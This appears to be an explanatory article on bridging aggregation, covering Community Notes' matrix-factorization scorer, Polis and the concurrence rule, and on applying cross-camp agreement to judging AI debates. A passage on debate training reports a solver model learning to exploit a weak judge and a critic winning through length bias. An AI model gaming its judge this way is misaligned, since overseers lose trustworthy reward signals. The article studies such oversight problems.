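# Aggregating verdicts across judges who hold opposing beliefs: Community Notes and AI debate

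## Judges with opposing beliefs and the rule of cross-camp agreement

Bridging aggregation is a family of rules for combining many people's judgments into one verdict. These rules give extra weight to agreement between people who usually disagree, or issue no verdict without it. The best-known example is Community Notes, a feature of the social network X (formerly Twitter). Volunteers write short notes that correct or add context to other people's posts, and a note appears publicly only when raters who have tended to disagree with each other find it helpful. AI safety researchers have encountered a related problem with debate, a proposed method in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge picks one. The judge may decide based on prior beliefs rather than the arguments.

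In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used questions that people tend to answer according to a broader belief. One question of this kind is whether the supersonic aircraft that crashed in 2000 was on a commercial flight or a test flight. It was on a commercial flight, but someone who thinks supersonic airliners never really existed will lean towards the test flight. Suppose that 60 of 100 judges doubt that such airliners existed and 40 do not, and that 80% of each group answer in line with their belief. "Test flight" gets 48 votes from the doubters and 8 from the others, and wins by 56 to 44. If the group sizes were swapped, the correct answer would win by the same margin on the same evidence.

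In general, if a share $s$ of the judges belongs to one group, and each judge answers in line with their belief with probability $c$, the expected share of votes for that group's answer is $sc + (1-s)(1-c)$. When $c$ is above one half, this share exceeds one half exactly when $s$ does. Adding judges in the same proportions makes the larger group's answer more likely to win. Carro and colleagues found something similar when they gave copies of one language model opposing beliefs and put them on panels split two to one. The majority vote preserved the majority's error, and panels of seven did not do reliably better.

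Good enough arguments can break the pattern. Suppose a strong case for the truth raises accuracy to 30% among the doubters and 90% among the others. With sixty doubters and forty others, the right answer gets 18 + 36 = 54 votes. If there are seventy doubters and thirty others instead, it gets only 21 + 27 = 48 and loses.

A judge's *prior* is what the judge believes before hearing the arguments, and judges who share a prior form a *camp*. On a platform that never asks raters what they believe, a camp is a group of raters with similar past ratings. A *belief-congruent error* is a wrong verdict in the direction of the judge's prior, such as when a doubter hears the case and still answers "test flight". For the answer "commercial flight", the doubters are *opposed* judges and the rest are *congenial* judges.

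Agreement between the camps does not expose a *shared error*, a mistake that judges make regardless of camp. If one side cites an accident report that does not exist, and no judge can look it up, doubters and believers may both accept it. Language models acting as judges are prone to shared errors. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) estimated how strongly errors correlate when a jury consists of copies of one model. On LLMBar, a test set for model judges, the correlation was between 0.944 and 0.972 for Qwen3 juries, a level at which extra jurors add almost nothing. Mixing model families did not restore independence either. In *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, Voudouris argues that human juries in AI debate help when jurors' errors are relatively uncorrelated, but that pooling can amplify a bias the jurors share.

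A rule may also issue no verdict in some cases, so describing its performance takes two numbers. *Precision* is the share of issued verdicts that are right, and *coverage* is the share of cases in which the rule issues a verdict. Higher precision usually means lower coverage, as Carro and colleagues found with a simple filter, the judge's own confidence. Their human judges were right 61.3% of the time after a debate. Accuracy rose to 74.0% among judgments held with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100, and to 75.0% at a threshold of 85, which only 27.6% of the judgments met.

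The simplest bridging rule, the *concurrence rule*, takes one judge from each camp and issues a verdict only if both give the same answer. For the crash, the judges would be one doubter and one believer. The doubter's prior can no longer produce the verdict "test flight" alone, because the believer would also have to give that answer, against her own prior. If both judges make the same error, the rule still issues it as the verdict.

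### Debate and consultancy

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for a person to judge directly. Two systems state their answers, then take turns making short statements, and a human decides who won. The game is zero-sum, so one system's gain is the other's loss. In the paper's example, one system recommends Alaska for a holiday and the other Bali. Bali sounds warmer, but the first system objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and the second replies that an expedited one takes only two weeks. The judge only has to follow this one line of argument, not consider everything that bears on the choice. The paper draws an analogy from complexity theory. A judge restricted to fast (polynomial-time) checks can verify solutions to problems in the class NP, but by watching two perfect debaters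 the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, a class that most theorists believe to be much larger. With real judges, debate works only if lying is harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues call an empirical matter. Experimenters often assign the sides. In the study by Carro and colleagues, one debater always defended the wrong answer, and each had three turns of at most 100 words.

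Carro and colleagues compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for one answer, right or wrong, and the judge can question it before choosing. They credit the protocol to a 2023 paper by Julian Michael and colleagues, and use it to imitate ordinary training on human feedback, where nobody argues the other side. The comparison shows whether an opponent helps the judge. In their experiments, human judges became more accurate after a debate but not after a consultancy.

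A judge's mistakes matter more when its verdicts are used as training rewards, because the system being trained adapts to whatever the judge rewards. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, calls the problem of rewarding good behaviour that people cannot efficiently judge *scalable oversight*. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes how debate might address this problem for systems that match or exceed human abilities. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker model as judge. The solver's reward was the share of eight judge votes in its favour. When the solver worked alone, its reward kept rising while the accuracy of its solutions fell, because it had learned what the judge wrongly accepts. Adding a critic,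 rewarded for convincing the judge that the solution was wrong, kept the judge reliable for much longer and raised peak accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%.

The critic could also exploit the judge. In early runs without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer texts and won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. Random mistakes by the judge mostly add noise to a reward like this one, but a debater can learn to cause mistakes that always lean the same way, and a judge's prior produces such mistakes. UK AISI's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* therefore treats systematic human error as a weak point of debate.

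### Where the cross-camp rule comes from

Community Notes began with simple vote-counting and adopted a bridging rule later. Twitter started the pilot, under the name Birdwatch, in January 2021 with 500 contributors on the first day. Baxter, Coleman and colleagues recall in *The Making of Community Notes* that a note then counted as valid if 84% of its ratings were "helpful". This threshold was high, since *Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022) reports that raters called notes helpful 58% of the time on average over the first 45 weeks. But the threshold did not control who voted, and outside researchers pointed out that a coordinated group could abuse the rule. Vote-counting was a particular worry because the project published both its data and its code.

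The Community Notes team spent a long time on variants of PageRank, an algorithm for ranking web pages by their links, before it settled on bridging, which selects notes that people find helpful even though they disagreed in their earlier ratings. The system infers the line of disagreement from the ratings, without being given anyone's political leaning. It does this by matrix factorization, which fits a sparse table of ratings with a few numbers per rater and per note. If no note on a post meets the bridging requirement, the post carries no note.

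A related idea was already at work in Polis, an open-source tool for large public consultations whose development began in 2012. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, describe how it works. Participants submit short statements and vote to agree, disagree or pass on one another's. The software places each participant on a two-dimensional map according to their votes, divides the map into two to five opinion groups, and scores each statement $c$ by multiplying the groups' rates of agreement:

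$$C(c) = \prod_{g} P(g,c), \qquad P(g,c) = \frac{1 + \text{agree votes in } g}{2 + \text{all votes in } g}$$

The added 1 and 2 put a group that has not voted at one half. Without them, the product is the chance that participants drawn at random, one from each group, would all agree with the statement, so it expresses the concurrence rule as a score. The Computational Democracy Project, the non-profit behind Polis, presents the measure in *Group Informed Consensus* as a counter to the tyranny of the majority, because one small group united against a statement can keep its score low even if every other group supports it unanimously. According to the same page, the score can vary significantly with how the software groups participants. Taiwan used Polis in its consultations on regulating Uber and Airbnb.

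The name "bridging-based ranking" dates to at least February 2022, when Aviv Ovadya, then a fellow at Harvard's Belfer Center, used it in a post on the center's blog, *Can Algorithmic Recommendation Systems Be Good For Democracy?* (2022). That May, in *Bridging-Based Ranking*, Ovadya (2022) defined it as ranking that rewards behaviour that bridges divides, for example by favouring content that leads to positive interactions across diverse audiences. He was thinking of social media feeds, which he said reward divisive posts because those posts hold attention, and he cited Birdwatch and Polis as early cases of bridging. In *Bridging Systems*, Ovadya and Thorburn (2023) later stated the goal as mutual understanding and trust across divides. That definition does not include truth, though Ovadya did mention, as a possible added benefit, that Birdwatch suggested bridging "may even help identify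 misinformation".

### How it differs from other ways of counting

Suppose 100 raters are split into two opposing camps, one of 90 and one of 10. Note X has the approval of 86 raters in the larger camp and 1 in the smaller. Note Y has the approval of 68 in the larger camp and 8 in the smaller.

| Rule | Note X | Note Y |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 87%, passes | 76%, passes |
| Supermajority of 84% | 87%, passes | 76%, fails |
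| Balanced average of the camps, above half | 53%, passes | 78%, passes |
| Unanimity | fails | fails |
| Concurrence of two raters, one from each camp | both approve in 10% of draws | both approve in 60% of draws |
| Polis's group-informed consensus | 0.16 | 0.56 |

Birdwatch's original threshold would have published Note X, the partisan note, and held back the one that both camps like. A balanced average, which counts each camp equally whatever its size, ranks the notes correctly but still passes Note X, because near-total enthusiasm in one camp makes up for rejection in the other. Unanimity requires agreement across camps, but it lets any single rater block a note, so almost nothing would pass in a large crowd. A bridging rule allows dissent within a camp as long as neither camp as a whole opposes the note.

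Applying this rule to debate takes some care because Community Notes raters judge whether a note is helpful, whereas debate judges pick an answer. Helpfulness ratings depend on more than accuracy. Wojcik and colleagues observe that a well-sourced note can be rated poorly because it reads as combative, and that large groups may rate a misleading note helpful when it fits what they already believe. The Community Notes team also considers that a correct note may not be worth showing if it will not inform people across the divide, and that showing it could even reduce trust in the system. A missing verdict is a bigger problem for someone who runs a debate to find out which answer is right.

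How useful a cross-camp rule is to that person depends on whether agreement between opposed camps tracks the truth or only what both sides find acceptable, and on how many cases the rule leaves undecided. Baxter and colleagues are confident that people who have disagreed substantially tend to agree that a note is helpful only when it is also very accurate. But by the team's own account, most notes proposed on Community Notes never reach this kind of agreement.

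## How Community Notes scores a note

Community Notes publishes a note when a number called the *note intercept* is high enough. The number comes from a statistical model that Wojcik and colleagues described in 2022 and fitted to ratings from the Birdwatch pilot. The model's only input is which rater gave which rating to which note, so it doesn't use the text of the note or the post.

### The ratings and the prediction

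The ratings form a table with a row for each rater and a column for each note. A cell holds 1 if the rater called the note helpful, 0 if the rater called it unhelpful, and is empty if the rater didn't rate it. The paper's notation has only these values, but raters could later answer "somewhat helpful", which the production scorer counts as 0.5. Nearly all the cells are empty. Notes in the pilot had a mean of 10 ratings and a median of 4. The researchers therefore dropped notes with fewer than 5 ratings and raters with fewer than 10. That left 7,088 notes, 3,261 raters and 124,241 ratings, which still fill only about one cell in 186.

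Simply averaging each column would make a note's score depend heavily on who happened to rate it. Most ratings came from people who came across a note while using Twitter normally, so followers of a post's author were much more likely to rate the notes on that author's posts. Wojcik and colleagues also cite a study in which Birdwatch contributors tended to rate notes written from the opposing political side. A good note can therefore get a low average, or a partisan note a high one, depending on how many opponents rate it.

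The model tries to separate the note from its audience by predicting every rating as a sum:

$$\hat r_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

Here $u$ stands for a rater and $n$ for a note. The number $\mu$ is the same for every rater and note, and measures how readily raters in general call notes helpful. The rater's intercept $i_u$ measures leniency. Someone who approves of almost everything has a high $i_u$, so one more "helpful" from that person raises a note's score very little. Each rater and each note also has a *factor*, $f_u$ or $f_n$, a number that places them on the main line of disagreement in the ratings. The product $f_u f_n$ represents the effect of viewpoint. It raises the predicted rating when the two factors have the same sign and lowers it when the signs differ. The note intercept $i_n$ is the helpfulness that leniency and viewpoint don't explain.

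For example, a note might have an intercept $i_n$ of 0.3 and a factor of 0.5, with $\mu = 0.2$. For a rater with a leniency of 0.1 and a factor of 0.8, the prediction is 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.3 + 0.4 = 1.0, a clear "helpful". For an equally lenient rater with a factor of −0.8, the last term is −0.4 and the prediction is 0.2. This kind of model is usually used in recommender systems, which would show the note only to the rater who will like it. Community Notes discards the rater-specific terms and keeps $i_n$ as a single score for everyone.

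The algorithm finds all the numbers at once by gradient descent, which changes them in small steps to reduce the prediction error. If two raters keep agreeing about notes that divide other raters, factors of the same sign predict their ratings better, so gradient descent moves their factors toward the same sign. Which side ends up positive is arbitrary, because flipping the sign of every factor leaves the predictions unchanged.

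Raters can lie anywhere along the line, including near the middle, so the model, unlike Polis, does not need to sort people into groups first. Wojcik and colleagues tried adding a second factor for each rater and note, but it reduced the error on ratings not used in the fit only from 0.076 to 0.073, so they kept one.

### Penalties and thresholds

The filtered pilot data give the model about 20,700 numbers to estimate, with roughly six ratings for each. Many different sets of numbers would fit so few ratings about equally well. Wojcik and colleagues choose among them by minimising a loss that adds a charge for large numbers to the squared prediction error:

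$$\text{loss} = \sum_{\text{ratings}} (\hat r_{un} - r_{un})^2 + 0.15\,(\mu^2 + i_n^2 + i_u^2) + 0.03\,(f_n^2 + f_u^2)$$

Such penalties, known as regularization, are routine in statistics, but their relative size here is unusual. The penalty is 0.15 on intercepts and 0.03 on factors, so the algorithm penalizes an intercept five times as heavily as a factor of the same size.

Suppose a note's ratings are 0.8 higher than $\mu$ and leniency predict, and all of them come from raters with a factor of 1. Either the note's intercept or its factor could close the gap. An intercept of 0.8 would add 0.15 × 0.8² = 0.096 to the regularization penalty, while a factor of 0.8 would add only 0.03 × 0.8² = 0.019. Fitting the model therefore attributes most of the approval to shared viewpoint. When approval comes from both sides, only the intercept can raise the prediction for everyone, because a factor that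 raises it for one side lowers it for the other.

The intercept then determines the note's label. If it is 0.40 or more, the note is "currently rated helpful" and appears under the post. If it is −0.08 or less, the note is "currently rated not helpful". Any note in between is labeled "needs more ratings". Wojcik and colleagues say they penalized intercepts heavily because they preferred missing good notes to showing bad ones. Most notes in the pilot were highly polarized, but the notes with the highest and lowest intercepts tended to have factors near zero.

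### A worked example

A small calculation shows how the penalties produce bridging. It is an illustration with round numbers, and the actual scorer would not return exactly these values. Fix $\mu$ at 0.2 and every rater's leniency at 0, and give each rater a factor of either +1 or −1, so that there are two camps. Only the note's intercept $i$ and factor $f$ remain unknown. If each rating carries its own penalty, as the printed loss suggests, the average loss per rating is

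$$L(i,f) = \text{mean}\big[(r - 0.2 - i - f_u f)^2\big] + 0.15\,i^2 + 0.03\,f^2$$

plus a constant. At the minimum both derivatives are zero, which gives two equations:

$$1.15\,i + m f = \bar r - 0.2, \qquad m\,i + 1.03\,f = \text{mean}\big[f_u (r - 0.2)\big]$$

Here $\bar r$ is the share of all ratings that are helpful, and $m$ is the average factor of the people who rated the note. When both camps supply the same number of ratings, $m$ is zero and the equations separate. If $h_+$ and $h_-$ are the shares of helpful ratings in the two camps, then

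$$i = \frac{\bar r - 0.2}{1.15}, \qquad f = \frac{h_+ - h_-}{2.06}$$

If everyone in both camps supports the note, $\bar r$ is 1 and the intercept is 0.8 / 1.15 = 0.70. If all of one camp and half of the other support it, $\bar r$ is 0.75 and the intercept is 0.55 / 1.15 = 0.48. If all of one camp and none of the other support it, $\bar r$ is 0.5 and the intercept is 0.3 / 1.15 = 0.26.

If only one camp rates the note and every rating is helpful, $m$ is 1 and the right-hand side of both equations is 0.8. Subtracting one equation from the other leaves 0.15$i$ = 0.03$f$, so the factor is five times the intercept. Substituting 5$i$ for $f$ gives 6.15$i$ = 0.8, and the intercept is 0.13.

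| Who rated the note, and how | Note intercept | Note factor | At the 0.40 threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both camps, all helpful | 0.70 | 0 | passes |
| Both camps, all of one and half of the other helpful | 0.48 | 0.24 | passes |
| Both camps, all of one and none of the other helpful | 0.26 | 0.49 | fails |
| One camp only, all helpful | 0.13 | 0.65 | fails |

The note with perfect ratings from a single camp scores lower than the note that half its raters rejected, because the penalty on intercepts is five times the penalty on factors. If both penalties were 0.15, the one-camp note would score 0.8 / 2.15 = 0.37, just short of publication. If the two penalties were swapped, it would score 0.65 and pass easily. The penalty on factors has no effect on the intercepts of notes that both camps rated in equal numbers.

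The printed formula could also mean that the penalty applies once per note, however many ratings the note has. For a note with ten ratings, the four intercepts would then be 0.79, 0.54, 0.30 and 0.13, in the same order and on the same sides of the threshold.

The model also correctly ranks the two notes from the comparison of counting rules. The camps in that example had 90 and 10 members. Note X got 86 approvals from the large camp and 1 from the small one. With $m$ = 0.8, its equations are 1.15$i$ + 0.8$f$ = 0.67 and 0.8$i$ + 1.03$f$ = 0.69, which give an intercept of 0.25. Note Y, with 68 and 8 approvals, gets an intercept of 0.41. So note X fails with 87% approval, and note Y narrowly passes with 76%.

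But the score is more permissive than the concurrence rule. When both camps rate in equal numbers, an intercept of 0.40 corresponds to an average approval of 0.2 + 0.40 × 1.15 = 66%. In this example, a note can reach that with approval from all of one camp and only 32% of the other, so it can pass even though about two thirds of one camp reject it. With equal numbers, the score works like an equally weighted average of the two camps' approval rates, with a high threshold. It is stricter when all of a note's raters come from one camp.

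A few raters from the opposing camp can also decide whether a note passes. Suppose 20 people rate a note, 19 from one camp and 1 from the other, and the 19 all approve. If the twentieth also approves, the intercept is 0.47 and the note passes. Otherwise, the intercept is 0.21 and it doesn't. A rater whom the algorithm has placed in the wrong camp, or who has built up a misleading record, could therefore change the outcome. The effect is probably smaller in the real fit, because the model can also adjust that rater's leniency and factor to account for a surprising vote.

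A note's score also depends on how far its raters are from the center of the line. Suppose again that only one camp rates the note and all its raters approve, but each has a factor of $a$ instead of 1. The note's intercept is then 0.8 / (1.15 + 5$a^2$). At $a$ = 0.5 the intercept is 0.33 and the note fails. At $a$ = 0.3 it is 0.50 and the note passes with no votes from the other side. Weak partisans count almost as neutral raters, so the protection against one-sided approval works only if the fit spreads the raters far enough apart.

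### Filtering the raters and fitting again

The 2022 algorithm fits the model twice. The first fit produces provisional labels, which are used mainly to decide whose ratings count in the second. Wojcik and colleagues wanted to keep very low-quality raters from influencing the scores. They had no outside measure of quality, so they compared each rater's ratings with the provisional labels.

A rater stays in if at least 66% of their *valid ratings* match those labels. A rating is valid only if it concerns a note provisionally labeled helpful or not helpful, is among the note's first five ratings, and was made within 48 hours of the note's creation. The last two conditions are meant to prevent copying. A note received no label before its fifth rating, and Twitter published the rating data 48 hours late, so early raters had no published verdict or ratings to follow. Once a rater passes, the model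 uses all their ratings to score notes, including late ones.

A rater also needs at least one valid rating. Someone who always rates notes sixth or later has none, and neither does someone who only rates notes that remain undecided. The algorithm drops both, however good their judgment is.

Raters who also write notes must meet two further conditions once one of their notes has five ratings. They must have written at least five provisionally helpful notes for each unhelpful one, and their notes must have an average intercept of at least 0.05. Together, the filters removed about half of the raters and half of the ratings. The second fit produced final scores for 5,787 notes, with the same thresholds of 0.40 and −0.08.

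The filter rewards raters for agreeing with verdicts that required support across viewpoints, rather than for agreeing with the majority. In the toy example, a rater who reliably approves of notes that only their own camp likes gains no matches from doing so, because those notes stay undecided. The rater loses matches only by approving of a note that ends up as not helpful or rejecting one that ends up as helpful. The test is still circular in one respect, because if the first fit gets a label wrong, raters who saw the mistake lose standing and raters who shared it gain standing.

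Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) point out in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* that the model gives all raters above the cut-off equal influence once it has accounted for ideology. A rater who matched 67% of the labels counts as much as one who matched all of them.

### Changes to the production system

The system now running on X still uses this model, but Community Notes has added a good deal to it. According to the project's description of its code repository, Community Notes exports the scorer's code from an internal copy whenever it deploys an update, and it publishes notes, ratings and contributor data daily. Outsiders can therefore download the data and run the scorer themselves.

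The rater filter changed early. For notes created on or after May 18, 2022, a valid rating no longer has to be among the first five. It has to precede the note's first label other than "needs more ratings", and the 48-hour limit remains. A later version of the rules, in Community Notes' *Contributor helpfulness scores*, also penalises raters for approving of abusive notes. It keeps the cut-off of 0.66 but computes the rater's score as

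$$\frac{s - 10h}{t}$$

where $t$ is the number of valid ratings, $s$ the number that matched the note's final label, and $h$ the number of notes the rater called helpful although other raters had broadly agreed that they were harassing or abusive. A separate matrix factorization measures that agreement. The penalty is severe. A rater with 36 matches in 40 valid ratings has a score of 0.90, but a single such approval reduces it to 26 / 40 = 0.65, and the rater's votes drop out of the second fit.

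By March 2025, several scorers were running side by side, according to the documentation of Community Notes (2025). They share the same model and parameters but use different subsets of the ratings. The *Core* model covers countries where the programme is well established, such as the United States. It uses ratings by users in those countries on notes that got most of their ratings there. An *Expansion* model covers areas where Community Notes has recently launched, and *Topic* models cover notes on particular subjects. A further step reconciles the results into one status per note.

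A line of disagreement that describes American politics well may describe another country or subject badly, so it makes sense to fit separate models, though each then has fewer ratings. The Topic models therefore skip the rater filter and count ratings even from raters with poor records, because the filter tends to remove too many ratings for a confident prediction.

The software assigns posts to topics by looking for certain seed words. A classifier trained on the posts then extends the topics to posts without seed words. The classifier can also remove a post with a seed word from its topic if the post's score for "unassigned" exceeds a threshold. An update on February 28, 2025 raised that threshold from 0.85 to 0.99, so more posts with seed words stay in their topic.

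The same update added another way for a note to fail. The scorer splits a note's raters by the sign of their factor and calculates how favourable each side's ratings are, from 0 to 1. A note becomes "not helpful" if neither side's figure exceeds 0.4, the average of the two is at most 0.3, and at least three people on each side have rated it. A note with 40% support on one side and 20% on the other now fails. In the worked example, such a note would have an intercept of (0.3 − 0.2) / 1.15 = 0.09, far above the old limit of −0.08, which corresponds to an average approval of 11%. Community Notes introduced the rule to improve the proposed notes that contributors see. It is close to a concurrence rule for rejection, since both sides have to dislike the note. The 2022 score has no equivalent requirement for approval, which depends on the intercept alone.

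Another rule deals with accuracy more directly. Raters can give reasons for a rating, including "incorrect". The scorer uses the factors and other data to work out which raters would be unlikely to call a given note incorrect. If a surprising number of them do, the note has to clear a higher threshold, and a strong enough signal blocks it completely. The rule can therefore stop a note that has enough approval overall.

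Community Notes has also lengthened the wait before a note appears. A note with few ratings can cross the threshold and fall back below it as more ratings arrive, so a second model, a logistic regression, estimates whether a note is about to lose its helpful status. On March 3, 2025, Community Notes raised the maximum time this model can hold back a doubtful note from 30 minutes to 180, and introduced a minimum wait of 30 minutes for every note. The model had been calibrated to delay at most 25% of the notes that would end up as helpful, and the team raised that limit to 60%. During the wait, contributors see the note as a preview and can keep rating it.

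Two weeks later the delay became more selective. From March 17, a note assigned to a topic can wait longer if the Topic model does not yet have enough ratings to be confident. According to Community Notes, an update on March 18 gave the delay model data on sudden bursts of ratings and on other notes under the same post. If raters keep marking those other notes as unnecessary, the post may not need a note, and raters will probably respond to a new one the same way. The wait can now also end early, once the model predicts that the note will stay helpful. The original matrix factorization score still determines the note's final status.

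The scorer stops revising a note's status after a stabilization period. On December 12, 2024, Community Notes began applying this rule to statuses that the Expansion model decides. Stabilization prevents a late wave of votes from changing a note's status, even when those votes would have corrected a mistake.

More recently, Community Notes announced that it is testing an alternative scorer, the Gaussian Model, which it expects to identify many more helpful notes. For now, only a random test group sees the additional notes. Community Notes has also added a check based on randomly sampled raters. If a note is about to gain helpful status but scores significantly lower with this sample, the difference counts against it. Matrix factorization can correct for raters' viewpoints, as far as their past ratings reveal them, but it cannot detect whether a group has agreed to rate the same note, which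 is harder to do when the raters are chosen at random.

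## When agreement between opposed judges is evidence of truth

A model with two judges shows how reliable a verdict under the concurrence rule is. The question has two possible answers, and each judge's prior favours a different one. A judge is right with probability $c$ when their prior favours the true answer and with probability $w$ when it favours the false one. Assume for now that $c$ and $w$ are the same in both camps and that errors are independent, meaning that on a given question, one judge's error doesn't change the probability of the other's. The numbers used in the model below are illustrative.

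Both judges are right with probability $cw$ and both are wrong with probability $(1-c)(1-w)$. The rule's coverage is the sum of the two, and its precision is

$$\frac{cw}{cw + (1-c)(1-w)}$$

This exceeds one half when $cw$ is larger than $(1-c)(1-w)$. The second product expands to $1 - c - w + cw$, so the condition reduces to $c + w > 1$.

The condition can be written as $c > 1 - w$. A judge gives the answer that their prior favours with probability $c$ if it is true and $1-w$ if it is false, so the condition requires only that the judge give that answer more often when it is true than when it is false. Opposed judges don't each have to be right more often than wrong.

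In the example of the supersonic airliner crash, if 80% of each camp answer in line with their belief, believers are right 80% of the time ($c = 0.8$) and doubters 20% of the time ($w = 0.2$). The sum is exactly 1, so when a doubter and a believer agree, they are right half the time. The strong case for the truth raised $c$ to 0.9 and $w$ to 0.3. The two judges then agree in 34% of cases and are right in 79% of those, although the doubter alone is wrong 70% of the time. The concurrence rule doesn't depend on the sizes of the camps, whereas the majority vote failed on the same evidence once doubters made up 70 of the 100 judges.

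With $c$ = 0.9 and $w$ = 0.6, both judges are right in 54% of cases and both are wrong in 4%. The rule decides 58% of cases and gets 93% of those right. A judge picked at random would decide every case and be right 75% of the time. This example is probably generous, since the human judges of Carro and colleagues were right 61.3% of the time after a debate.

### Why the opposed judge's vote counts for more

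Suppose both judges answer "commercial flight". Each vote multiplies the odds that this answer is right by the probability of that vote if the answer is right, divided by its probability if the answer is wrong. The believer gives this answer with probability 0.9 if it is right. If it is wrong, the truth is uncongenial to her and she misses it with probability 0.4. Her vote therefore multiplies the odds by $c/(1-w)$ = 0.9 / 0.4 = 2.25. The doubter gives the answer with probability 0.6 if it is right. If it is wrong, the truth is the answer he already favours, and he misses it with probability 0.1. His vote therefore multiplies the odds by $w/(1-c)$ = 0.6 / 0.1 = 6.

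If the odds start even, the two votes together raise them to 13.5 to 1, a probability of 93%. Most of the evidence comes from the judge who voted against his prior.

The same arithmetic can overturn a majority. Suppose three judges all lean towards the test flight, and two vote for it while one votes for the commercial flight. The two votes multiply the odds of a test flight by 2.25 × 2.25 = 5.06, and the dissenter's vote divides them by 6. The commercial flight is then more likely to be the right answer, at 54%, despite getting only one of the three votes.

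Opposed priors also change how often the judges err together. The table compares three ways of choosing two judges who are each right 75% of the time on average, and assumes that each camp's prior is right on half of the questions. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) gives a general formula for the middle row. If $K$ independent judges are each right with probability $p$ and wrong with probability $q$, a unanimous verdict is right with probability $1/(1+(q/p)^K)$.

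| Two judges | They agree in | Right when they agree |
|---|---|---|
| From the same camp | 67% of cases | 87% |
| With no camps, errors independent | 62.5% of cases | 90% |
| From opposed camps | 58% of cases | 93% |

Judges from the same camp tend to fail on the same questions, those where their prior is wrong. On those questions they agree 52% of the time, and 31% of their agreements are wrong. Judges from opposed camps tend to fail on different questions, so their errors are negatively correlated across the whole set. The correlation is +0.12 in the first row of the table and −0.12 in the last.

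The 93% is an average over all verdicts, and a particular verdict may deserve less trust. Suppose the doubters' answer is true for 90% of questions about aviation history and the believers' answer for the other 10%. The odds that the believers' answer is true are then 1 to 9 before the judges give a verdict. A joint verdict for that answer multiplies the odds by 13.5, to 1.5 to 1, so such verdicts are right 60% of the time. Joint verdicts for the doubters' answer are right more than 99% of the time, and the overall precision stays at 93%.

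### What a split is worth

When the judges disagree, each has nearly always given the answer their own prior favours. If the camps are equally reliable, this split is equally likely whichever answer is true, so it is not evidence for either answer. The same is true of the rarer split in which both judges vote against their priors. No rule for deciding these cases would beat a coin toss, so abstaining discards no useful evidence.

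The concurrence rule reaches 93% accuracy by issuing a verdict only when the judges agree. It withholds the split verdicts, which are 50% right, and leaves the judges' own accuracy unchanged. If it instead tossed a coin on every split, it would be right in 54% + 21% = 75% of all cases, exactly as often as a single judge drawn at random.

When judges in one camp are more accurate than judges in the other, a split along belief lines is evidence for the more accurate camp's answer. Suppose a judge in the better camp is right with probability $c$ = 0.95 when their camp's answer is true and $w$ = 0.8 when it is false, and that these probabilities are 0.9 and 0.4 for a judge in the other camp. The two judges then split along belief lines with probability 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.57 if the better camp's answer is true, and 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 if the other camp's answer is true. If each answer is equally likely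 beforehand, the better camp is right in 0.57 / (0.57 + 0.18) = 76% of these splits.

The rule abstains on all of them. It decides 57.5% of cases with 96% precision, while the better judge alone would decide every case and be right 87.5% of the time. Someone who needs an answer every time is better off asking the better judge. But they have to know which camp is better, and each camp is likely to name itself. If they choose wrongly, the belief-congruent errors return, because the verdict follows the chosen camp's prior whenever the judges disagree.

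In larger panels, some splits are informative even when everyone is equally reliable. Sasahara and colleagues consider 14 independent advisers, each right 70% of the time. If they split 8 to 6, twelve of the votes cancel, and the majority is right with probability 0.845, the same as for two advisers who agree. When two equally reliable judges disagree, their votes also cancel if they come from opposed camps. If they share a prior, the vote against it counts for more, like the dissenter's vote among the three doubters.

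### Errors that fool both judges

So far the judges have erred together only by coincidence. Suppose that in 10% of cases something in the debate, such as an invented accident report, fools both of them, and that their errors are independent in the other 90%. With $c$ = 0.9 and $w$ = 0.6, the share of cases with a right verdict falls to 0.9 × 0.54 = 0.486. The share with a wrong verdict rises to 0.9 × 0.04 + 0.1 = 0.136, so precision drops from 93% to 78%.

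Coverage rises at the same time, from 58% to 62%, so someone who tracked only how often the camps agreed would think the debates were improving.

Requiring more judges to agree makes this worse. If two judges from each camp must all agree, precision would be 99.5% with independent errors, but it is 72% with the shared error and falls to 59% with three judges from each camp. Each additional judge may block a correct verdict by dissenting, but nobody dissents when something fools every judge. Sasahara and colleagues call this kind of result the "paradox of unanimity" and point out that a unanimously wrong panel looks exactly like a unanimously right one. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine language models and found that they were right 90.9% of the time when they all agreed, compared with the 99.99% expected if their errors had been independent.

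Opposed judges can also err together without any deception, because some questions are harder for everybody. Suppose half the questions are easy, with $c$ = 1 and $w$ = 0.9, and half are hard, with $c$ = 0.8 and $w$ = 0.3. The averages are still 0.9 and 0.6, but precision falls from 93% to 89%. It is 100% on the easy questions and 63% on the hard ones.

The model can be used to count the errors the rule removes. In the original example, the judge for whom the truth is uncongenial makes a belief-congruent error in 40 of 100 cases. In 36 of them the other judge answers correctly, so the rule issues no verdict. In the remaining 4 the other judge also errs, against her own prior, and the rule issues a wrong verdict. The rule therefore removes 90% of the belief-congruent errors from the verdicts, but it leaves those cases with no verdict instead of the right one. It never removes a shared error.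 Once the model includes shared errors in 10% of cases, they account for 10 of the 13.6 wrong verdicts per 100 cases, and precision could not exceed 90% even if the judges made no other mistakes.

### Jury theorems and correlated votes

The classical argument for asking many judges has the same weak point. Condorcet's jury theorem (1785) concerns a majority vote between two answers, one of which is correct. The theorem, as stated in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, assumes that each judge has the same probability of being right, above one half, and that the judges are right or wrong independently. The probability that the majority is right then increases with the number of judges (considering only odd numbers, to avoid ties) and approaches 1.

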